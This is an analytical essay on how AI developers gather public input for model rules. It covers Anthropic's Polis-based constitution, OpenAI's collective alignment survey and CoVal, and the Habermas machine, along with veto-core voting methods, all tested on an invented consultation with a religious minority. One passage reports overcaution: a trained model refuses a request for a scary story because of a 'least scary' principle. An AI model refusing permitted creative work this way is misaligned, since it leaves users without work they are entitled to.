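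The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each. If the smaller group was about 35% of the sample, it would have cast about 49 of those. An agreement rate of 85% based on 49 votes has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so chance may have decided some of the closer cases.

The cut-off of 0.723 came from the length of Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues wanted the public's list to resemble that constitution, because they did not know whether training would work with a very different one. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. Every rule therefore had at least about 72% agreement in each group, which strongly protected the smaller group, but nobody had decided that this was the right level of protection. The median statement scored 0.70, so a somewhat longer Anthropic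 constitution would have led them to include rules with less support.

### The statements that fell out

Some statements failed because few people liked them, including proposals that AI should be an ordained minister, that it should have emotion, and that developers should not train it on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others failed because they divided the two groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. This left the model with no agreed rule on which should take priority.

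Several of the organisers' opening statements are also missing from the final list of 75 principles, presumably because they scored too low. These include statements that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities, rectify historical injustices, and protect free speech even when it is offensive.

The company's own constitution had four principles against offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The public's list has none, although one of the opening statements was a proposal to respect non-Western perspectives. A bridging score measures agreement only among the people who vote, and all the voters lived in the United States, so most of the people those four principles protected had no say.

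But the public also added a protection that the company had left out, a principle asking for responses that are understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Disabled people did not need their own opinion group to win it, because both groups already supported it. This is encouraging for minorities whose requests are uncontroversial, but it doesn't help much with a request like Rule 3, the ban on depicting C's sacred figures, which most of A and B reject.

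Huang and colleagues conclude that people mostly agreed about how AI should behave. They measured polarisation as 1 minus the difference between the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed, so 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25. However, this index counts all voters together, so a rule can score low even if every member of a small religion opposes it. If a religion with 14% of voters rejected a rule that everyone else approved, the rule would score 0.28, close to the median.

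### What the trained model did differently

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two of another model's responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then moves the other model toward the preferred kind of response. The researchers therefore had to reword each public statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They trained one model on the public's list of principles and one on the company's, and kept everything else the same.

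| Prompt | Model trained on the public's rules | Model trained on Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Was the moon landing faked? | A clear no, with evidence | No view either way |
| Should we ban dogfights to the death? | A clear yes | A refusal to advise |
| Tell me a very scary story about death | A refusal | A scary story |

The refusal in the last row follows from a principle in the public's list that favours the "least scary" response. The people who approved it may well have been thinking of a menacing chatbot, not ghost stories. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

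The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who used them found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out information, the public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, including disability. Its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every American political group, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. Both groups had supported impartiality, and the training seems to have made the model apply this to politics by withholding opinions.

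The experiment shows that a developer can train a working model on rules chosen by bridging. It doesn't show that bridging chose better rules than a majority would have, because the researchers did not train a third model on the statements with the most overall support. Participants agreed so much that those statements might have been similar to the ones bridging chose. The tests did not directly measure how well the models followed their principles. Claude continued to rely on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated.

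### OpenAI's survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

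The company used two methods to turn these gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The company then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others, and set aside the rest as impractical or wrong in principle.

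OpenAI says it focused on preferences that people shared, but its automated method rewarded closer agreement with the participants as a whole. Unlike bridging, this could reward a change that pleased 86% of them and annoyed the other 14%. The 80% agreement rate might also conceal a group that agreed much less often. OpenAI recognises that disagreements can reveal cultural divides where no single default satisfies everyone, and leaves these to future research. It also did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

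OpenAI had some good reasons not to follow the public automatically. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little opportunity to consider whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But OpenAI's internal review also limited which rules the public could change. OpenAI is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, and users cannot override those rules.

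### CoVal and the highest average rating

The survey also produced a dataset of the criteria people used to judge the answers, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, participants rated six suggested criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to +10 (a response should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

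The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria, even when they conflict. The core version keeps at most four per prompt. Language models, with human review, merge redundant criteria and then select compatible ones with the highest average ratings.

An average rating can favour a rule that one group detests. The table applies this method to made-up ratings of two rules from the invented consultation.

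| Proposed rule | A (560) | B (300) | C (140) | Average of all participants | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: jokes about any religion | +6 | +4 | −10 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Rule 2: neutral description | +3 | +3 | +3 | 3.00 | 3 |

Rule 1 has the higher average among participants even though every member of C gives it the lowest possible rating. Bridging would favour Rule 2. Unlike approval votes, though, ratings record how strongly people feel. If A and B cared a little less about religious jokes and rated Rule 1 at +4 and +3, its average would fall to 1.74 and Rule 2 would win. An average therefore gives C some protection when the majority is nearly indifferent, but not when it is enthusiastic.

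Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. In one of their prompts, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria for this prompt include affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious conservatives would reject this criterion, and a bridging score that treated them as a separate group might well have excluded it. Gay people could reply that the criterion protects them and that conservatives should not be able to remove it. Bridging would only leave out a criterion that one of these minorities opposed, without resolving the dispute in favour of either.

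OpenAI presents CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. Its scores predict people's choices only moderately well. In a second study, 982 participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The full version is probably more useful for studying minorities because it preserves the disagreements that the core version removes. Other researchers have since used the data to test veto-based voting methods.

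### Answers that both sides approve

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses a method much closer to bridging, but to evaluate models rather than to write their rules. It treats an answer to a political question as neutral if people on both sides of the issue approve of it. A large user study found that broad approval was possible even on highly contentious issues. Approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than approval of answers written for one side.

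The models' usual answers did less well. Answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models leaned liberal, while Grok's won much less approval from the two sides together than other answers could. All did worse when users phrased their questions in a charged way. Even the best answers rarely averaged more than 0.70 approval on either side.

In Anthropic's consultation, by contrast, the median statement had a Polis score of 0.70, so at least about 70% of each group agreed with it, or about 84% if the two groups agreed at the same rate. The two studies measured approval differently, so the comparison is rough. But it is consistent with the scary story example, where people seem to have agreed on a principle more easily than they would have agreed on its results. A developer that wants to know whether C would accept a rule should probably show C's members some of the answers it leads to as well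 as the rule.

The political study can overlook small groups because the researchers picked the issues themselves and assumed that each had known sides. A religious minority that belongs to neither side has no approval score of its own, so an answer could pass the test while offending nearly all of its members. The researchers suggest that future versions use clustering to find a set of positions that represents the population more fairly.

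People also can't approve of an answer they are never shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. In every country, some people preferred answers that reflected religion and tradition, and others preferred secular ones. The models' English answers were almost all on the secular and individualist side, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

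Developers usually learn what people want by showing them up to four answers and asking which is best. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from one model in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. A grieving person who wants a reply that mentions faith may have to choose among four secular condolences. The data will then record a preference for one of those four, and no later calculation, including bridging, can recover the person's preference for a reply that mentions faith.

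Asking the model for four answers that represented diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer to 60%. For its survey, OpenAI had also generated responses from several points of view. Meta has released 233,319 comparisons that people made between more varied answers. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can use the data to compare ways of combining preferences.

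### The Habermas machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas machine writes new proposals and chooses among them. This could help with a weakness of bridging for AI rules, which is that a rule's wording stays fixed even if a more moderate version would win more votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants, who discussed social and political questions in small groups.

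Each member of a group first writes an opinion. One language model turns the opinions into 16 possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system repeats this until it has four winning statements, which the members themselves then rank. They write criticisms of the top-ranked statement, the system generates revised versions, and the members vote again.

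Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, minority opinions had more than proportional weight. This is encouraging for minorities, but it is an average across many groups of at most five people, so it does not guarantee anything to a particular minority.

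Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the system's voting rule, the Schulze method, is majoritarian. It elects any option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, however much the losing side dislikes it. In the paper's example, a system drafts 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. The insult wins if a slight majority prefers it.

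The invented consultation gives a similar result. With the rankings used earlier for the alternative vote, Rule 1 would beat Rule 2 by 690 to 310, Rule 3 by 860 to 140 and Rule 4 by 510 to 490. The Schulze method would therefore choose Rule 1, which every member of C ranks last.

Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a developer can change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. Researchers tried several rules in a predecessor of the Habermas machine, including one that counted only the most dissatisfied participant. But methods that compare how strongly people feel may reward those who exaggerate, which is one reason the Habermas machine uses rankings. Chooi and colleagues would keep rankings and let every coalition block a share of the possible statements, with the share depending on the coalition's size.

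A better voting rule would still depend on the model that predicts the rankings. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may be less accurate for people from underrepresented groups and for those who write in non-standard English. If its predictions for the members of C are wrong, the simulated election will count votes that they would not have cast. Showing people the predictions and letting them correct mistakes could help prevent this.

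The system would also have to work for far more than five people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people among 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages. If the participants in the invented consultation were seated at random, about 22 tables would have no member of C, and C would hardly ever have a majority at one. C's objections would have to last through three rounds of compromise, mostly among people who do not share them. The extra weight that minorities gained from writing criticisms might help, but nobody knows whether it would persist through all three stages.

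*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes the different objection that high rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the system merely found wording they could all tolerate. The second possibility is a practical problem for a behaviour rule. Members of A and C might all accept that "the model treats every religion with respect", with A assuming that this allows gentle jokes and C assuming that it forbids them. The dispute would return when a user asked for a joke about religion, and the model's training would settle it.

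### Who has the last word

In all of these projects, the public gave advice. OpenAI said in March 2026 that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI considers public feedback alongside internal findings, safety policy and the needs of new products. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, models should serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

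Anthropic also wrote Claude's January 2026 constitution itself. Under it, Claude should aim for value judgments that a wide range of people can feel comfortable with. This resembles bridging, but nobody takes a vote to check whether people are comfortable with them. Claude has to judge what would be widely acceptable in a particular conversation.

No religious, ethnic or political group holds a veto over either document, but the developers can reject any proposal, however much support it has. If OpenAI needed the consent of every department involved, its lawyers would have the kind of blocking right that Bosnia gives Croats. A minority that dislikes a default can complain, lobby for a law or take part in the next consultation, but it cannot make the company change the default.

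There is a reasonable case for keeping these consultations non-binding. The companies are responsible for what their models do, and a sample of 1,000 people may overlook a danger or leave out most of the world. A binding vote could also make a mistake hard to reverse. But companies have commercial interests, and a consultation they can ignore gives a minority little protection, even if the scoring method is fair.

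A developer could give up some of this discretion without letting the public set its safety rules. It could announce a cut-off before voting starts and promise to adopt every proposed default that passes. Anthropic set its cut-off after the vote, and OpenAI left the decision to its reviewers. Even then, the organisers would still choose the opening statements, remove unsuitable proposals and turn the winning ones into training instructions. In Anthropic's consultation, about three quarters of the submitted statements were removed before scoring began.

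## Blocking power in proportion to numbers, without named groups

A group veto works only if somebody decides which groups hold it, and Polis protects a minority only if the software gives that minority a group of its own. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a veto that doesn't require sorting voters into groups. Any set of voters may block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the electorate, even if its members don't know each other. The options that no set of voters can block form the proportional veto core.

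According to Ianovski and Kondratev's *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), Moulin extended a procedure that Dennis Mueller published in 1978. In Mueller's version, each voter proposes an option, and the status quo is added to the list. Voters then take turns striking out the option they like least until one remains. Nobody gets their worst outcome, but the winner can depend on who goes first. Moulin gave blocking power to coalitions instead of individuals, so the order no longer matters and there can be any number of options.

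### When a coalition can block

A coalition blocks an option if this holds:

*share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − coalition's share of the voters*

A coalition with 30% of the voters must therefore agree that more than 70% of the options are better.

In Ianovski and Kondratev's example, 60 people rank three options a, b, c, and another 40 rank them b, c, a. The alternative vote would elect a on first preferences. But the 40 block a, because they prefer two thirds of the options to it and need more than 60%. Everyone prefers b to c, so the whole electorate blocks c. Only b survives, because the 60 prefer just one third of the options to it and would need more than 40% to block it.

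Whether b is the better choice depends on what the group is deciding. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that if b were a president, 60% of the public would constantly challenge it, but if a were the settlement of an armed dispute, it would be unlikely to stop the violence. A default for an AI model seems closer to the settlement, because everyone has to live with it and it doesn't need a majority's daily support to keep working.

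### Why something always survives

Suppose each of 1,000 participants has one point, and each of the four proposed rules is eliminated once it receives 250 points. All participants assign their points at the same steady rate, each to the remaining rule they like least. The last rule to be eliminated wins. Ianovski and Kondratev call this method veto by consumption.

No coalition could have blocked the winner. While the winner remains, each member of a coalition spends points only on it or on rules that member likes even less, so no points go to the rules they all prefer to it. If the coalition met the condition for blocking the winner, its members would have more points than it takes to eliminate every rule outside their preferred set. They would then have eliminated the winner before the end, but the winner is the last rule left. Since some rule must always be last, the core is never empty.

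Moulin also showed that any more blocking power could leave every option blocked. Suppose there are four rules, and four equal groups each rank a different one last. If 25% of voters were enough to block their last choice, all four rules would be blocked. The condition therefore requires more than 25%.

### The core of the four proposed rules

The table applies Moulin's condition to the ballots used earlier for the alternative vote. For each rule, it shows the coalition that can block it most easily or, if none can, the one that comes closest.

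| Rule | Coalition | Share of options its members all prefer | Share they must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: jokes about any religion | C (14%) | 75% | 86% | survives |
| Rule 2: neutral description | Everyone who prefers Rule 1 (69%) | 25% | 31% | survives |
| Rule 3: no depiction of C's sacred figures | A (56%) | 75% | 44% | blocked |
| Rule 4: A's moral view first | B (30%) | 75% | 70% | blocked |

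Group B can block the rule it likes least, but group C can't, although each group is unanimous about which rule is worst. With four options, a group needs more than a quarter of the voters to block its last choice. If a rule needed a majority in every group, C would block Rule 1.

The core also leaves two rules, and the developer may need one. Veto by consumption gives the following result.

| Points left | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
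|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| When Rule 3 runs out | 188 | 250 | 0 | 116 |
| When Rule 4 runs out | 156 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| When Rule 2 runs out | 79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule 1 wins, as it did under the alternative vote. C spent all its points against Rule 1 but did not have enough to block it. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing from the core by Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. That also elects Rule 1, by 2,060 points to 1,820.

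So the core gives C no protection here, but it limits majorities more than the alternative vote does. Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, compared how large a bloc must be to secure the result it wants under different methods. Under the alternative vote, if more than half of the voters rank the same options above all others, one of those options always wins. Under the proportional veto core, a bloc with a shared favourite among four options can guarantee that option wins only if the bloc has more than 75% of the voters. Kondratev and Nesterov rank the core among the best methods for protecting minorities because it combines weak majority power with strong veto power.

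### Who fills the slate

C could block Rule 1 if it ranked that rule last among at least eight options. With ten options, for example, C would prefer 90% of them to Rule 1, which exceeds the 86% threshold. C could do this without gaining members or any member changing their mind about jokes, because the slate would contain more rules that C prefers to Rule 1.

So it matters who writes the proposals. Members of C could submit extra drafts that they prefer to Rule 1. But the sponsors of Rule 1 could submit a second version, perhaps with slightly gentler jokes. If C ranked the two versions ninth and tenth out of ten, it could block only the one in tenth place, because it would prefer just 80% of the options to the one in ninth. C can never block more than the 14% of options it ranks lowest, however many options there are.

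A longer slate can also make the outcome worse for everyone else. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, measure this by placing voters and options on a map, where voters prefer nearer options. They compare the total distance from all voters to the winner with the smallest total for any option. For the proportional veto core, the winner's total can be up to 7 times the smallest with four options and 19 times with ten. With the best methods that use only rankings, it is never more than 3 times the smallest. These are worst cases, and most elections would fall far below them.

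Kizilkaya and Kempe study a family of methods between these extremes. Each voter approves her top *k* options, and each approval gives an option one point. Each voter then casts *k* vetoes. Each veto takes a point from her lowest-ranked remaining option, and an option with no points left is eliminated. A group with more than 1/*k* of the voters can block its last choice. With ten options, C could do this only if *k* were at least 8, and at *k* = 8 the worst case is 17 times the smallest total. Giving C any protection would therefore mean giving up most of the majority's guarantee.

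A developer could discourage padding by weighting the options, so that ones with little support count for less. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) examines several kinds of weights, including each option's share of first choices. With that weighting, adding drafts that nobody ranks first would change nothing. But on the four proposed rules, it would remove the compromise. The 69% who prefer Rule 1 to Rule 2 could block Rule 2, because a group that size needs the options it prefers to have more than 31% of first choices, and Rule 1 has 34%. Rule 1 would be the only rule left unblocked.

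Weighting by first choices can also produce a tie between two options even when every voter prefers one to the other. Rossi shows that adding a tiny weight to every option fixes this without worsening the worst case for voters as a whole. This fix would not help C, whose problem is that few people outside the group share its first choice.

### Statements written by AI

Chooi and colleagues extend the core to slates with no fixed length. Because a language model can write endless versions of a statement, they measure the size of a set of statements by how likely the model is to produce one of them. If everyone in a coalition prefers the same 70% of the model's output to a given statement, the coalition counts as preferring 70% of the options.

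With unlimited options, the core can be empty. Suppose the statements are numbered without end, and everyone prefers each statement to the one before it. Whatever statement the method chose, all the voters would prefer the next one and block the chosen one. Chooi and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, ε. A coalition can block a statement only if its members all prefer more than 1 − (their share of the voters) + ε of the options to that statement.

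In Chooi and colleagues' procedure, the model writes a batch of statements. The organiser picks a voter at random, asks which of the remaining statements she likes least, and removes it. The organiser repeats this with newly picked voters until one statement remains. Chooi and colleagues prove that the batch needs to grow roughly with 1/ε², whatever the size of the population. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

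That independence from population size is useful to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the number of statements needed for the guarantee is large. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,800. Just 30 would very probably include an acceptable one, but the organiser would not know which. With a tolerance of 0.1, C could block only statements in the worst 4% of what the model writes, and a group with less than 10% of the voters could block nothing. A tolerance of 0.01 would require about 1.5 million statements, more than any participant could read, so another model would have to predict the votes.

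Much smaller batches did well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 American voters with varied backgrounds, writing a statement as each voter and ranking all 100 statements from that voter's perspective. Each voting method then used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The table shows, for three topics, the average tolerance needed before no coalition in the full population could block the winner. Lower values are better.

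| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| Borda count | 0.75% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Schulze method | 1.08% | 0.30% | 0.33% |
| Alternative vote | 2.03% | 0.63% | 0.50% |
| Plurality | 8.65% | 1.58% | 1.28% |
| Random choice | 6.09% | 0.82% | 0.72% |

The methods finished in the same order on all six topics tested and on rankings from real elections. The Schulze method, which the Habermas machine uses to pick its statements, did worse than veto by consumption. But the Schulze method's average on abortion was still only about 1%, so it does not seem to override large minorities often. An average could hide a few bad cases, though, and simulated voters may have tidier opinions than real people.

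The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement itself. This worked fairly well for the mixed population. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, a model given only the topic wrote abortion statements that needed an average tolerance of 27.8%, worse than picking one of the voters' statements at random. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced this to 10.7%, compared with 0.13% for veto by consumption.

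How much C can block with its 14% also depends on the model that writes the statements. C could block all the drafts that insulted it if they made up only 1% of the total, but fewer than half if they made up 30%. Chooi and colleagues say that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest picking voters at random and having the model write from each one's point of view. About 14% of the drafts would then come from C's viewpoint, provided the model could imitate it well. It may not be able to, since Zhang and colleagues found that models' ordinary answers are almost all on the secular side.

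### Deciding which answers are acceptable

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit, rather than which one should win. Society could permit all of them or none. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones she finds acceptable.

The acceptability marks matter because Moulin's original core can choose an option that no voter finds acceptable. Suppose three voters rank four options. Each voter ranks a different option last, and all three rank the remaining option third. Each voter can block her last choice, so only the remaining option survives. It wins even if all three voters find it unacceptable and each of the other options is acceptable to two of them.

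Dong and colleagues first change the condition so that people can help block an option only if they find it unacceptable. They call the result the disapproval veto core. An option is then excluded only if a coalition of people all reject it and agree on enough better ones. But the disapproval veto core can still include an option that hardly anyone accepts, if its opponents disagree about what would be better.

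The approval-weighted veto core deals with this by comparing a coalition with the people who approve of the option instead of the whole electorate. A coalition of people who all reject an option can block it if this holds:

*coalition's size / number who approve > 1 − share of options that every member prefers to it*

If more people reject an option than approve it, the left side exceeds 1 for the whole group of opponents. They can then block the option even if they agree on no better alternative, so every permitted option has the approval of at least half the voters. A coalition of *s* people out of *n*, up to half the electorate, can always block a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options.

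| Coalition's share of voters | Share it can block, disapproval veto core | Share it can block, approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 14% | 14% | 16.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

A simpler way to require majority approval would be to double everyone's blocking power, but that would give even tiny groups twice their proportional share. Opponents of an option could also lose their ability to block it when more people who reject it join the vote. If the newcomers disagree with them about the alternatives, the original opponents become a smaller share of the electorate. The approval-weighted version avoids this because new opponents do not change the number who approve.

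Of the four proposed rules, both versions permit Rules 1 and 2 and exclude Rules 3 and 4. The disapproval veto core excludes Rule 4 only narrowly, since 255 members of B reject it and at least 251 are needed. C still cannot block Rule 1. The 133 members of C who reject it equal 18.4% of the 721 people who approve it, and with four options they need more than 25%. They could block it under the approval-weighted version if it came last among six options.

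### The test on CoVal

Dong and colleagues tested these methods on 319 cases from OpenAI's CoVal data. In each case, participants had ranked four responses to a prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The researchers counted participants as approving every response they did not flag.

| Method | Cases where it permitted a response that a minority could block | Cases where it permitted a response that fewer than half approved |
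|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 50 | 0 |
| Disapproval veto core | 0 | 52 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definitions, but the 50 and the 52 show that both problems occur in real judgements of AI answers, each in about one case in six. When Dong and colleagues doubled everyone's blocking power instead, they found the odd side effect in at least 31 cases.

The "minorities" in this test are small sets of individuals who judged the same prompt. Hitzig and colleagues report an average of about 17 participants per prompt, so a coalition of five could typically block its last choice among four responses. The test does not show whether these people shared a religion or anything else. Flagging was optional, so some participants may have disliked a response without flagging it. Counting any who did as approving makes support look wider than it was.

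In 175 of the cases, at least one response had no flags. In most of these, the approval-weighted version also permitted responses that someone had flagged. Dong and colleagues propose a further step that compares the permitted responses in pairs and, if any have everyone's approval, keeps only those. This would suit a developer who needs a single default. Without it, the developer can choose any permitted response, including the one that a minority likes least.

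Dong and colleagues found the same weaknesses outside AI. In all nine of their political survey datasets, the disapproval veto core permitted a candidate whom fewer than half of the voters approved. In 37 of 60 simulated decisions about who should receive a kidney, majority approval permitted options that a minority could block, but it did so in none of the political datasets.

### Dishonest votes, disagreement and very small groups

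All these guarantees assume that people vote honestly, and group A would have a good reason not to. Its 210 members who rank Rule 1 first could swap their second and third choices, Rules 2 and 4, on their ballots. All 560 members of A would then appear to prefer Rules 1 and 4 to Rule 2. Those two rules are 50% of the options, more than the 44% A needs, so A would block Rule 2 as well as Rule 3. B would still block Rule 4. Only Rule 1 would survive, and everyone in A prefers it to Rule 2.

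Ianovski and Kondratev prove that a computer can quickly find such a strategy for any voter who judges the surviving options by the worst of them. They also cite earlier research suggesting that voting by veto leads to the same result as honest voting if all voters are equally strategic, which is less reassuring when one group is better organised than the others. Dong's disapproval rule makes this trick harder, because at least 501 members of A would have to declare Rule 2 unacceptable, but only 196 really reject it. Dong and colleagues leave the general question of honesty to future work.

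Members of a coalition must also agree on which options are better than the one they want to block, and this requirement matters most to people who object for different reasons. The 279 participants who reject Rule 1 could block it among four options if they all ranked it last. They cannot block it on the actual ballots, because the opponents in A prefer only Rule 4 to Rule 1 and some of those in B prefer only Rule 2. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) explores guarantees for groups whose members agree only approximately, and extends the core from single winners to whole rankings.

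A very small group may be unable to block any option even if all its members agree. If ten of the 1,000 participants belonged to the same religion, there would have to be at least 101 options before they could block the one they liked least. People can rank four options, or perhaps ten, but hardly anyone would rank 101 with care.

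## Which minorities each method protects

A religion with ten members among 1,000 participants is too small for a proportional veto, but it could block a rule under a group veto if it had been recognised as a group. The best method therefore depends on the minority. The table shows the results for group C, which has 14% of the participants in the invented consultation. Group C wants Rule 1 (jokes about any religion) to fail and Rule 3 (no depiction of its sacred figures) to pass.

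| Method | Rules adopted | Does C stop Rule 1? | Does C win Rule 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 1, 2, 4 | no | no |
| Group veto | 2 | yes | no |
| Alternative vote, one winner | 1 | no | no |
| Majority, plus 25% in two groups | 1, 2 | no | no |
| Majority, plus 25% in all three groups | 2 | yes | no |
| Polis, cut-off 0.15, C in its own group | 2, 3 | yes | yes |
| Polis, cut-off 0.15, B and C merged | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | yes |
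| Veto by consumption, one winner | 1 | no | no |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 1, 2 | no | no |

C gets both things it wants in only one row. That outcome requires the software to put C in its own group and the developer to adopt a rule that only 49.2% of participants approve.

### Five test cases

A group veto best protects a recognised minority from a harmful rule. C can stop Rule 1 however small C is, and knows this before anyone votes. Requiring 25% approval in every group works almost as well. Polis can produce the same result, but C learns whether it has a group of its own only after people have voted. The alternative vote protects C least, because Rule 1 can win with votes from A and B alone.

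A veto is much less useful to a minority that wants a protection. Horowitz observes that when every group can block the others' claims, the system often deadlocks on the questions it was meant to settle. A and B are lukewarm about Rule 3, and under a group veto that is enough to defeat it. A Polis score counts 40% approval as partial support, so Rule 3 can outrank a more popular rule. C might do even better by changing its request. Rule 3 is nine approvals short of an overall majority, and adding an exception for art history might well gain them.

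Group vetoes and bridging both do little for minorities that nobody has recognised. Gay people had no veto in Northern Ireland, and bridging software identifies the main divide, which may have nothing to do with them. Bridging can even work against a small group if people on both sides of the main divide share a prejudice against it, because a rule that expresses that prejudice will score as common ground.

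The proportional veto core avoids this problem because it needs no list of groups and no clustering. As Dong and colleagues point out, an approval total can't distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from a cohesive minority that ranks an option near the bottom. The core can, but it gives a minority blocking power only in proportion to its size. A religion with 10% of the participants, spread across both political camps, could block its last choice only if there were at least 11 options.

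Majority approval often does no harm on this measure, although in about one in six CoVal cases it permitted a response that a coalition could block. In the median case, a coalition could have blocked the most vulnerable response it permitted only if everyone had at least 1.75 times the standard blocking power.

When a small group feels strongly and the majority only mildly, approvals and rankings don't record the difference. Ratings do, but they give people a reason to exaggerate. Dong and colleagues describe their disapproval veto core as a game in which voters have equal budgets to spend on excluding options, which suggests another way to measure intensity. But with four rules on the list, C's 14% of the total budget is too small to exclude any of them.

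If the developer instead put 40 proposals on ten topics into a single list, each exclusion would take 2.5% of the total, and C could make five. It could use all five on religion and none on topics it barely minds about, so how strongly C objects would count without anyone having to report it. But A could exclude 22 proposals, and few people would rank 40 with care. The core also guarantees only that at least one proposal on the whole list survives, so some topics might end up with no rule.

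Finally, a group may obstruct in bad faith. No voting method can detect this, because a ballot cast to obstruct looks the same as a sincere one, but the methods differ in how much the group can block. With a simple veto, C could block every proposal. It could do the same under Polis if it had its own group, since 140 votes against everything would push C's estimated agreement below 1% and lower every proposal's score. Under the approval-weighted core, C could be sure of blocking at most 16.3% of the options, so it would have to choose which ones to block. C could not block anything alone if a rule needed support in only two of the three groups.

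Protecting C through a group veto or Polis involves a trade-off, because the power that lets C stop Rule 1 also lets it stop Rule 2. A court that examines C's reasons, as Bosnia's does, can tell the two cases apart.

### Who gains from writing a moderate rule

Horowitz expects candidates to moderate because they want to be elected. Polis does not reward people for writing popular statements. Community Notes publishes successful notes, but this seems to be a weak reward. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* compared volunteers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Publication made them only 5% more likely to write another. This result doesn't show whether publication leads them to write more moderately.

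Sponsors who care about a rule have a stronger motive, but they are less flexible than politicians. A candidate can abandon an unpopular position and still get the office she wanted, while a sponsor who waters down Rule 4 until B accepts it may no longer care whether it passes. Sponsors also need to see how each group voted and then try again, which a consultation with a single vote doesn't allow.

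An elected panel would restore Horowitz's motive, provided its members wanted re-election. But if all 1,000 participants elected C's member, A could choose her. Bogaards describes a similar problem in Bosnia, where all voters in one half of the country elect the Croat member of the presidency, and most of those voters are Bosniaks. They chose Komšić, from a multi-ethnic party with mainly Bosniak support, and Croat parties complained that he did not represent Croats.

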